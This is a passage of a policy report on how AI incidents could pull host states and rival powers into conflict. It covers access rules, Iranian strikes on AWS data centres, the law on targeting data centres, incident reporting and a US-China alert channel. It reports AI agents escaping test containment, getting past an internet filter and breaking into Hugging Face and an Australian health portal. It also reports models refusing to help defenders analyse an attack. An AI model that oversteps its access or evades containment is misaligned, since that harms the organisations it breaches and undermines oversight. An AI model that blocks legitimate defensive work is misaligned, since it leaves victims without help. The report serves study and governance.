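Third states enter the dispute because companies have offices in more than one country. In July the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, recounted a Financial Times finding that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to China's armed forces. The sales were apparently legal, because that list restricts what the Pentagon itself may buy and American export law did not bar the subsidiaries from using AI services.

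Developers had set their own access rules, which differed. Google allowed use in Singapore and Hong Kong but banned distillation. OpenAI excluded users in China and Hong Kong but served some Chinese-owned companies in places where it thought it could enforce its protections. In June it suspended users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation. Anthropic refused to serve customers in China or foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. In a June letter to a US Senate committee, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude despite these restrictions.

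An access rule can depend on where users are, who owns their employer or which passport they hold. The Commerce Department's June order depended on nationality. The table compares how simplified versions of these rules would treat four imaginary users.

| User | Rule by location (China excluded) | Rule by ownership (Chinese-owned firms excluded) | Rule by nationality (all foreigners excluded) |
|---|---|---|---|
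| Singaporean engineer at a Chinese firm's Singapore office | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Chinese researcher at an American developer in California | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| British analyst at a British bank in London | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Shanghai firm using an American reseller's account | Allowed unless detected | Allowed unless detected | Allowed unless detected |

A location rule misses the Singapore office because it connects from Singapore. An ownership rule covers the office but depends on accurate ownership records. A nationality rule blocks so many harmless users that Anthropic switched its models off altogether. A company that lies convincingly about its identity can evade all three rules.

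Singapore's government has to accept whichever rule Washington or the developers choose. If Washington asked it to report which local companies have Chinese owners, cooperating would help one major power restrict the businesses of another. Refusing might lead developers to exclude Singapore altogether. Singapore would face this choice even though it had not trained any of the models or broken any agreement.

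Smaller states also have few legal powers over the developers. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the rules of 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer and found that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the European Union, none of these jurisdictions required a developer to have its model evaluated. Such a state can decide how people use a model within its borders but has little say over who else may use it.

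### Alternatives to country-based rules

The Atlantic Council compares the problem to the spyware trade. In 2013, dozens of countries added spyware to an agreement on exports of weapons and related technology, but some states never joined and others enforced it loosely. Companies moved their business to where the rules were weakest. When Israel's export controls restricted the Israeli spyware firm QuaDream, it set up a subsidiary abroad to reach European customers.

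The think tank therefore wants rules that cover the whole market. Resellers and business customers would have to disclose their real owners, and the Commerce Department could expand its Affiliates Rule, which extends export restrictions to companies that a restricted firm owns. These ownership rules best fit the Singapore case, but they would do less about fraudulent accounts because a person who invents a customer can also invent its owner.

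Another proposal is to track the executives and owners of restricted companies so that they could not start again under a new name. This is more precise than excluding a whole nationality, but governments would have to limit it to people with a documented role in a restricted company, or it might turn into suspicion of Chinese employees in general. The Atlantic Council also wants the United States to screen American investment in offensive AI abroad. That might slow the growth of new spyware-like firms, but it would not stop Alibaba from opening an account in Singapore, because Alibaba does not need American investors to do so.

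Joint action with allies would close the most gaps but also draw in the most third states. A Singaporean or Emirati official who enforced a shared American rule would be taking part in the rivalry. Under the three security agencies' approach, developers look for suspicious patterns of use and share their findings, which requires less of other governments. Thousands of near-identical questions from connected accounts are suspicious wherever the accounts are registered. Developers can also apply the same checks to an American competitor, so nobody has to treat Chinese ownership as proof of wrongdoing. These checks cannot reveal the purchase of other people's conversations, but of these options they seem the least likely to turn a commercial quarrel into a diplomatic one.

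### Iranian attacks on Amazon's data centres

A host state has more to lose when a dispute concerns a building on its territory. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated against several Gulf states, including the UAE and Bahrain, which host American military bases.

On March 1 Iranian drones hit two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone exploded near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

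AWS rents computing power to other companies, so the damage quickly affected other businesses and their customers. The ride and delivery service Careem, two payment firms and three large Emirati banks reported disruption. AWS divides each of its regions into several zones, each with its own power and cooling, so that customers can carry on if one zone fails, but the drones put two of the three Emirati zones out of action at the same time.

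A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole region offline. On September 15 AWS acknowledged that it could not recover data customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). Most customers had already moved elsewhere.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS ran US military work there. AWS declined to comment. Iranian state television said the attacks were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's forces. No public evidence shows that any of the three sites did military work. The United States generally requires cloud companies to keep its military data in America or on its own bases, and an Air Force contractor said that sensitive government work stays in facilities in the United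 States. He acknowledged the attacks might have affected less important data from contractors.

Washington's response is poorly documented. According to *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026), American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on March 5 in response. They were already bombing the city, so it is hard to know whether they chose these targets to retaliate or would have hit them anyway. On March 11 the UN Security Council voted 13–0 to demand that Iran stop attacking its Gulf neighbours, according to NDTV. China and Russia did not use their vetoes.

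Iran then threatened more companies. Its news agencies published a list of "enemy technology infrastructure" covering 29 facilities in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE, according to an analysis cited by Small Wars Journal (2026). On March 31 the Revolutionary Guards named 18 companies and promised to strike one of their facilities for every further assassination in Iran. Nearly all the companies were American, but IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* notes that the 18 included G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi.

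In early April a Revolutionary Guards general threatened to attack Stargate UAE, a data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi, if the United States bombed Iranian power plants. G42 is building the data centre with OpenAI, Nvidia and other partners. w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026) gives its planned capacity as one gigawatt. The OECD's *Iran Threatens Destruction of Stargate AI Data Center in Abu Dhabi* (2026) recorded no attack on the site as of April 6.

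These events show that a state at war will attack commercial data centres and may threaten others for leverage. They are weaker evidence about unintended conflict between major powers, because the data centres did not cause this war and Iran is not a major power. If American forces did bomb the Tehran sites in response, the attacks widened the range of targets in a war that both sides were already fighting.

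### When a data centre is a lawful target

The legal test for a military target applies to each building separately, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, so Amazon's contracts with the Pentagon are not enough to make one of its data centres a target. The building itself must serve the armed forces or be about to, and destroying it must bring a definite military advantage. A centre that stores personnel records for park rangers does not qualify, nor does one that helped train a military model before the war but no longer helps run it.

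An attacker must establish that a data centre has a military use, or a firm prospect of one, before attacking it, so it cannot lawfully bomb one to find out what it does. The prevailing view is that the attacker must treat the building as civilian if there is doubt. Iran's attacks were therefore unlawful if the sites had no military use and no firm prospect of one. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) goes further and describes them as likely war crimes.

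A building whose machines serve both an army and civilians is a harder case. Once part of it qualifies as a military objective, the whole building does. An attacker must still avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage, but states disagree about which harm counts. Suppose five of a data centre's 100 servers run military software and the other 95 serve banks. The United States and Israel hold that losing the 95 does not count as civilian harm, because an attacker cannot destroy the building in parts, while the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that it does. Both sides agree that injuries to staff and damage to neighbouring buildings count.

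The American view gives American companies less protection abroad. If the Pentagon used part of a data centre in the Gulf, an enemy could cite the Pentagon's own interpretation to justify destroying everything in it. Under the Red Cross view, a backup elsewhere might help, because the attacker would gain less from destroying one copy and would find it harder to justify the civilian losses.

In practice a government may attack on suspicion alone. A data centre can be as large as a small town, which makes it hard to hide, and it is valuable to the enemy's economy even if no soldier uses it. Armed forces also have increasingly good reasons to attack one. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* mentions that Ukraine runs its Delta battle management system on a public cloud and that AWS hosts the US military's Maven system. SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that data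 centres should not be lawful targets, but it also asks governments and companies to take precautions so that the centres do not become targets.

Separating military from civilian work would be the most useful precaution. It would leave fewer civilian buildings that an enemy could lawfully attack and make false claims of military use easier to rebut. Hickey and colleagues, lawyers at Mayer Brown, doubt that many companies can do this now, because governments often buy the same commercial services as everyone else. They suggest that companies at least label military work and tell potential enemies which facilities are civilian. An enemy would have little reason to believe such a statement without a way to check it.

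### Neutral states with military data

The UN's disarmament research institute warns in *Clouds of war* (2026) that cloud computing could spread a war to states that have stayed out of it. An army can use servers thousands of kilometres away, so an enemy that wants to disable them might have to attack a country that is not fighting.

The Israeli military reportedly kept intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands until 2025, when Microsoft cut off the unit responsible. The Netherlands was not at war, but if the servers were contributing to Israeli operations, an enemy of Israel could have argued that the data centre housing them had become a military objective. An attack there would have hit a member of NATO, whose members promise to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all.

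A data centre could draw two major powers into a conflict that neither wanted. During a crisis over Taiwan, for example, a cloud company might move American military work to a neutral Asian country to keep it running. The company might do this automatically, without any official in the host country knowing. Chinese forces might then disable the site, expecting Washington to treat the loss as minor. If the host government asked the United States for protection, Washington would have to choose between widening the war and abandoning the host.

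A cyberattack would be more likely than a missile strike, since China would want to avoid making another enemy. This fits the record of rivals showing restraint in their cyber operations against each other. But the attacker may not be able to limit the damage to military servers, and a country whose banks had stopped working would care little that they were not the intended target.

### Whether hosting brings protection

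Governments that invite American data centres may hope for protection as well as jobs and investment. A major power has a reason to defend a country where its companies have spent billions, which gives that country's enemies a reason to leave it alone. The UAE has already benefited from its relationship with Washington. The Trump administration agreed to give it the same access to advanced AI chips as European countries, according to the Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026).

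The attacks of 2026 weaken the hope that American data centres will protect the states that host them. American ownership did not deter Iran, and American retaliation in Tehran did not restore the damaged sites. The Stargate threat put the UAE in an especially awkward position, because the decision to bomb Iranian power plants was Trump's, but the complex Iran had threatened to attack in response was in Abu Dhabi. In September OpenAI still had not signed a lease for the complex, though the Wall Street Journal's report does not establish that the attacks were the reason.

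But Iran would probably have attacked the UAE and Bahrain even if they had not hosted Amazon's data centres. Both countries also host American bases, and Iran fired hundreds of drones and missiles at many kinds of targets in neighbouring countries. Without the data centres, it would probably have hit other targets in the UAE and Bahrain instead.

A small state's decision whether to host an American data centre depends on whether its own enemies or its protector's are more dangerous. Suppose a neighbour has a 2 per cent chance of attacking it each year over a local dispute, and hosting halves this to 1 per cent. Suppose also that the United States has a 3 per cent chance each year of going to war with a country within range, and that in half of those wars the enemy strikes the data centre. That adds 1.5 percentage points to the remaining 1 per cent, so the total risk rises from 2 to 2.5 per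 cent. With the other numbers unchanged, hosting makes the state safer only if the chance of such an American war is below 2 per cent a year. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that hosting makes more sense for a state with a dangerous neighbour than for one that is in danger mainly because of its protector.

A host might also be safer if both rivals depended on its data centres. Iran presumably lost little when Amazon's servers burned, but China would lose more from an attack on data centres in Singapore if its own companies were using them. Rules that shut Chinese companies out of American services there would protect American models but also remove one of Beijing's reasons not to attack the data centres.

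## Limits on developers and host governments

Many of these dangers begin inside a company, so a host state can act on them without a rival's agreement. It can require developers to contain their agents, report break-ins and let outsiders check their work. These measures can reduce the number of AI incidents or make a rival less likely to blame the state for one, but they have little effect on whether a rival responds with force once it has blamed the state.

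### Who may use an unreleased model

Stix and colleagues recommend that developers set tiers of access to internal models, based on what each employee needs and possibly on security clearance. Before anyone used a new system, the developer would test it for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. A dedicated team and an oversight board would supervise internal deployment and enforce the rules. The developer would also tell cleared staff and relevant government agencies what the system can do and how it is kept safe.

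Tiers of access would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the staff who ran the test were presumably entitled to use the models, and the agents themselves accessed systems they should not have. An oversight board might have helped on June 27, when on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop a test in which agents were misbehaving. But the board would have needed to receive the alert and have the power to overrule the researchers.

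*AI-Enabled Coups* focuses more on company leaders. It recommends security measures that bind even senior executives, and models that refuse to help anyone get around those measures. It also recommends that developers share their most advanced capabilities with several independent parties, so that no small group has sole use of them. This could make a foreign government less afraid of whoever controls the leading model, and so reduce its incentive to attack first.

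Sharing a model also creates more places from which someone could steal or leak it. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and a full copy appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the case as an example of accidental exposure.

Neither set of recommendations is binding, but California now requires some related disclosures. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to regularly send the state summaries of their risk assessments. Other laws might already apply to internal use. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and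 found that the word "deploy" could usually be read to cover more than public or commercial release. Even so, the company would apply most of its access rules itself, and outsiders could not see whether it made exceptions.

### Safer tests and temporary pauses

Developers have also tried to make their tests safer, but the incidents of 2026 had different causes. The American law firm Lowenstein Sandler compared three of them. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents, but they escaped through a flaw in the software that supplied them with programming packages. Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular misunderstood each other and left a test environment connected to the internet. Britain's AISI deliberately connected its test environment to the internet.

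Stronger isolation would have addressed OpenAI's failure, and a check of the connection before each test would have addressed Anthropic's. Neither would have helped in the British case, where the only sure protection was to keep the exercise off the live internet. But that restriction would have made it harder for AISI to measure the most its agents could do.

After the July attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and barred its researchers from using it. It also tightened controls on its infrastructure, accepting that this would slow research. In August, it paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks,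 as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

On September 20, about three weeks into OpenAI's large run, an agent in a training run got past an internet filter. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a wider pause in training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. This second pause suggests that the work done during the first had not solved the problem.

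A two-week pause would prevent few incidents just by reducing the time spent on training and testing. Two weeks is about 4 per cent of a year, so if incidents are proportional to the amount of training and testing, 20 a year would become about 19. The benefit depends on what the developer fixes during the pause. Pauses are also voluntary, and the developer decides when they end. A rival government could not easily confirm a pause from outside, because a data centre that has stopped training a model may still be busy serving customers.

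### Legal deadlines for reporting an incident

A prompt report works later in the sequence of events, by giving the victim an explanation before its officials conclude that the incident was a hostile act.

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission gained the power to enforce this a year later. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives developers two days to make a first report after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five after a serious cybersecurity breach, ten after a death and 15 after most other serious harm.

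California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to its Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives them 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred.

The definitions of a reportable incident matter as much as the reporting deadlines. California's law mainly covers incidents that kill or injure people or realise a catastrophic risk, and incidents in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York's law, as amended, largely follows California's. An AI agent could therefore break into a foreign ministry's computers, copy its files and start a diplomatic crisis without either law requiring a report.

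### Whether the rules would have shortened the Medicare delay

The Medicare breach shows how much these duties would achieve. OpenAI emailed Australia 84 days after the break-in. Fifty-five of those days had passed by August 12, the latest date on which OpenAI's security team could have recorded the breach. The table assumes that the legal deadlines ran from that date.

| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | Would it cover the breach? | Days from break-in to report |
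|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | State emergency office | Probably not | 70 |
| EU code of practice | 5 days for a serious cyber breach | EU AI Office | Doubtful | 60 |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours | State authorities | Probably not | 58 |
| OpenAI's promise of October 2026 | Immediately | The victim | Yes | 55 |

California's and New York's laws probably would not have applied, because the agent hurt nobody and evaded an Australian agency's controls rather than OpenAI's. The EU code is a closer fit, but the agent was internal to OpenAI and its victim was outside the EU. None of the three would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. Officials in California, New York or the EU might have learned of the breach weeks before Australian officials did, and would then have had to decide whether to tell them.

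The figures for the three laws are also best cases. OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. If a deadline starts only when a developer has determined that an incident occurred, the developer can argue that it was still investigating. A duty to warn the victim once the developer reasonably suspects an incident would weaken that argument.

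OpenAI introduced its own reporting framework on September 16, six days after it emailed Australia. The first six reports did not appear to include the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI puts cases affecting a third party on its "Slow Track", with an initial notice as soon as possible. Attackers could exploit a weakness that the victim has not yet repaired, which is a good reason to delay publication but not to delay a private warning to the victim.

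Even an immediate warning would not have changed the first 55 days. A reporting deadline cannot shorten the time a developer takes to notice what its agents have done, which depends on monitoring. According to Lowenstein Sandler, AISI discovered its agents' unsanctioned actions within four days and contained them about an hour after the alert. Anthropic found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. The earliest of those incidents dated from April, and none of the organisations had noticed.

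If OpenAI had discovered the Medicare breach in four days and warned Australia within three more, the delay would have been a week. A duty to monitor agents as they work, or to review their logs every few days, would do more to shorten such delays than cutting a 15-day deadline to three days.

Governments also have to be ready to receive a warning. OpenAI's email offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but staff found it on a Friday afternoon and began to check the claim only on Monday, according to Information Age's timeline. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, said that the inbox was checked once a day and tended to receive hoaxes. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also wanted investigators to examine why government systems had not detected the agent, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A phone line that officials answer at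 any hour would be a cheap improvement.

### Evaluators and inspectors inside companies

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, proposed such a line to the US government, and ways for the government to learn of problems before a developer reports them. A government agency would regularly interview employees of frontier developers. At least one hotline would have staff trained to recognise an AI emergency. Inspectors would work inside the companies and have access to security-relevant information, much as resident inspectors do at American nuclear power stations. The government would also write plans for particular emergencies and rehearse them.

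In one scenario, some employees believe that their company is about to let a dangerous system do research on its own. They are willing to warn the government but do not know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Interviews and a hotline could bring out such a warning before an incident. After an attack, an inspector could quickly confirm that it came from a company's test and that no official had ordered it.

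US law does not generally require such inspectors. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system for examining frontier models before their public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A pre-release review would have missed one of the models that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release it. In September Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could examine internal models, but a company can withdraw its pledge or limit what they see.

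Deciding how much access to give evaluators is hard. Someone who can only type questions into a model may miss dangers that would be visible in its internal workings or training data. But if an evaluator has the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, a foreign intelligence service could steal a complete copy. A theft meant to help a rival catch up might then cause another dispute between the two governments.

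Hurel and colleagues, writing for the British defence think tank RUSI, offer a way to weigh this trade-off. Their access–risk matrix gives an indicative severity for each combination of six types of access and seven categories of risk. The types of access range from asking a model questions to examining its training data or the computers that run it. The risks include theft of the model, deliberate changes to it, stolen passwords and access that stays open after an evaluation ends. The developer and evaluator can then choose precautions for that combination, such as access that expires or a limit on what data leaves the building.

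The matrix grew out of three workshops in late 2025 and consultation with 39 experts in all. RUSI proposes it as a basis for common standards, so no developer is obliged to use it. Google supported the project, and developers have an interest in how much access evaluators get, though the paper does not necessarily represent Google's views. The matrix also excludes access by government regulators and law enforcement, which is a more important limit here because a rival would probably worry more about a government official with a model's weights than about an independent researcher with them.

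Evaluators can also cause incidents, as the British exercise and Anthropic's misunderstanding with Irregular showed. Putting more evaluators inside companies would help only if they followed at least the same rules on containment and reporting as the developer's staff.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to control their models during training and use, including by preventing them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. An internal team and then an outside auditor would check that these controls worked, and an independent board committee would receive the results.

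The accord addresses the number of incidents, the first link in the chain. If every signatory had followed it in June, an auditor might have asked why OpenAI's staff kept testing after their alarms went off. The accord covers training as well as release, so it applies to internal models that a pre-release review would miss.

But nobody can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", while National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it creates no legal duty, sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. The accord does not name auditors or specify what they must test. Companies do not have to publish the results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. An unpublished audit could not reassure Beijing, even if it made the company safer.

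The list of signatories also has gaps. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. No Chinese developer signed, nor did outside testing firms such as Irregular. The published terms, as lawyers and reporters have summarised them, set no deadline for warning victims, so the accord would not have shortened the Medicare delay. The signatories left open the possibility that its measures could become law. If they do, a duty to warn foreign victims would be a useful addition.

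### Separate models, staff and sites

Separating military from civilian work is meant to change how a rival interprets an incident. If a developer's defence customers use their own version of a model, on their own machines, with dedicated staff, an agent that escapes from the company's commercial research has less connection to the armed forces. The labels that Hickey and colleagues suggest for military work would be a weaker substitute for separation. American rules on where cloud companies keep military data already separate some sites.

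Separating sites is probably easier than separating staff or models. Separating staff is hard because few people know how to train a frontier model, and a developer will want its best researchers to work on every important version. Separating the models completely may be impossible if the military and commercial versions come from the same original. A flaw in the original's behavior could appear in both.

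*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that armed forces buy AI from several providers. This would make a government less dependent on one company, but a rival could then associate more companies with the military. If all the leading American developers had defence contracts, Beijing could no longer assume that an agent built by one of them came from a purely civilian company.

The benefit also depends on whether the rival believes the separation is real. In the earlier illustration, a rival blames a state for 30 per cent of sensitive intrusions. If verified separation reduced that share to 20 per cent, the expected number of conflicts would fall by a third, but there would be no reduction if Chinese officials regarded the separation as a public relations exercise.

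### Defenders without access

Restrictions on powerful models can also make an attack harder to investigate. In July, safeguards on American models blocked analysis of the attack on Hugging Face because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's staff instead used the Chinese model GLM 5.2 to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days.

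Clément Delangue, one of the company's founders, concluded that all defenders "need more powerful models without restrictions", according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London argued more narrowly that restrictions favour attackers if legitimate defenders face them while attackers can still get capable models. He said the gap will widen as open-weight models improve.

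AI models that refuse to analyze evidence of a cyberattack could raise the risk of unintended conflict by delaying the victim's investigation. If a power company in an allied country found an intruder in its network during a crisis, every American model it used might refuse to examine the evidence. Its government might then have to decide, before analysts had finished their work, whether a foreign state was preparing a larger attack.

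In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) argues that a ban on Chinese models based only on their origin would have denied Hugging Face, an American company, the tool it used to defend itself. He accepts that such models could contain hidden weaknesses.

The usual reply is that developers should give vetted defenders more access and keep the safeguards for everyone else. CNA quotes Shrenik Kothari, a financial analyst, who favours "controlled capability allocation" over a single refusal rule. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme follows this approach. At its launch in February 2026, individuals could verify their identity, businesses could request access for whole teams, and researchers who needed the most permissive models could ask for an invitation. OpenAI's statement on the July attack encourages defenders to apply but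 does not describe how staff judge applicants.

OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to the programme only after the attack. A victim that has to apply while an intruder is still in its network may lose the time the model was supposed to save, so organisations would need approval in advance. Small hospitals and local governments are the least likely to think of applying early. The programme also leaves a company to decide which foreign defenders deserve help, and a refusal could look political.

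Vetted access would help a Chinese ministry least. OpenAI does not serve users in China, and the ministry would have good reason not to send records of its weaknesses to an American company. It could use a Chinese model, as Hugging Face did. Restrictions therefore leave most exposed those organisations in the United States and allied countries that depend on American models and have no alternative ready.

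Hugging Face advises defenders to prepare for an attack by choosing and testing a capable model that they can run on their own machines, which also keeps stolen passwords and other sensitive evidence in-house. It does not consider its experience an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Preparing a local model seems a better precaution than removing safeguards for everyone, although an organisation needs suitable hardware and somebody who knows how to use it.

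### Whether supervision increases entanglement

The more closely a host state supervises a developer, the harder it becomes to present the developer's accident as a private matter. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies might give the government information about their internal models in return for energy and better security. This exchange could prevent thefts and accidents, but Chinese officials would see a company that received energy and protection from Washington and shared its secrets in return.

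Supervision also gives officials knowledge, which strengthens any claim that the state failed in its duty to prevent an attack. If a resident inspector had seen OpenAI's alerts in June and the agents had then attacked a Chinese network, the US government could not truthfully have claimed ignorance.

If a host government does not know what a company's AI agents are doing, its officials cannot stop the agents or say what other systems they have entered, and a rival may not believe that the government did not know. An inspector could supply logs within hours, which would allow the host state to admit the company's mistake before the victim accused anyone.

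In the earlier illustration, if supervision halved the number of incidents but the extra suspicion raised the share blamed on a state from 30 to 45 per cent, the expected frequency of conflict would still fall from one every 133 years to one every 178. Supervision would stop reducing conflict only if the share doubled to 60 per cent. These numbers are invented, and a form of supervision that prevented few incidents could easily do more harm than good.

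Which agency supervises a developer probably makes a large difference to how rival states see the supervision. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has inspectors at American nuclear power stations, and few people would conclude that it runs them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is less reassuring because, as Hurel and colleagues note, its work was refocused in 2025 on national security, including the study of weaknesses and hidden foreign influence in adversaries' AI. China would have more reason to see the center's testers as part of the rivalry than it would inspectors from a civilian safety regulator.

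A host state could reduce this problem by letting inspectors stop a dangerous test but not direct research, barring them from passing a model's findings to intelligence agencies, and publishing those limits. Beijing might not believe that Washington kept to them. Still, the case for such supervision is stronger than the case against it, because incidents have already happened under light supervision and slow disclosure made them harder to explain. The case is considerably weaker if the officials who inspect a developer also buy its models for war or use its agents to spy.

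## Agreements and warning channels between major powers

Even a host state that supervises its developers well may still need a quick way to tell a rival what one of their AI agents has done. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create an incident channel through which either government can warn the other about a serious AI incident. They have published very little about how it will work.

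### The September agreement

Trump and Xi agreed to a formal dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. On September 20, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The negotiators left chip export controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

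The White House announced the agreement late on September 25, and China's State Council confirmed it the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost identical. Each establishes a dialogue about risks and benefits, with another session in or by November, and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text keeps "AI". China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but did not adopt it. This difference could lead to a dispute if an older, less capable model broke into a ministry's computer systems. Chinese officials could say that the agreement covered the incident, and American officials could reply that it covered only super intelligence.

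The two armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, according to CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), a Chinese list of the summit's results. The memorandum might matter as much as the AI channel, because officers would probably be the first to treat an intruder in a military network as an attack.

Two trade negotiators, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, lead the AI dialogue and held its first session during the September trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. They know each other and meet often, which helps in a crisis. But they do not command soldiers or run computer networks, and a tariff dispute could interrupt their meetings.

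### A channel still under construction

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the countries were still creating the channel, which each would use to tell the other quickly about serious incidents involving its own models, according to *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), an account of the official text by the Azerbaijani news agency Report.

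A week later, neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither had announced a separate date for the November session. The channel was therefore probably not working by mid-November.

Bessent had said that a formal mechanism might cover, for example, uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face would fit the first example, and criminals using ARTEX would fit the second. Espionage ordered by a government fits neither, and no government would report its own spying. However, officials often cannot tell at first which of these they are facing, as an analyst at Counterpoint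 Research pointed out in Lianhe Zaobao's *中美启动“超级智能”对话 美议员拟立法限制中国光模块*. The analyst expected defining a reportable incident to be harder than setting up the hotline.

A workable definition would depend on what an agent did, and the cause could be determined later. Each government might report any AI agent from its territory that entered the other's government, military or power networks without permission. If there were 20 serious incidents a year and one in 20 reached such a network, as in the earlier illustration, the channel would carry about one alert a year. A small staff could handle that but would get little practice.

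Bessent's reference to each country's own models raises a further difficulty, because a country may not know how its models are used abroad. Suppose a criminal in a third country downloads GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, and uses it to attack an American hospital. Neither the developer nor the Chinese government would have any record of the attack. A country could more easily fulfil a duty to report the actions of agents on its territory than those of models made there.

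EconoTimes also cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Washington and Beijing share no criteria for an alert and no understanding of how to respond to one. He looked to Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow for an example.

### What the United States and the Soviet Union built

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct link between their capitals. The link, often called the "red telephone", was a teleprinter, because a written message left less room for mishearing and gave the reader time to translate it. Operators at both ends tested it every hour.

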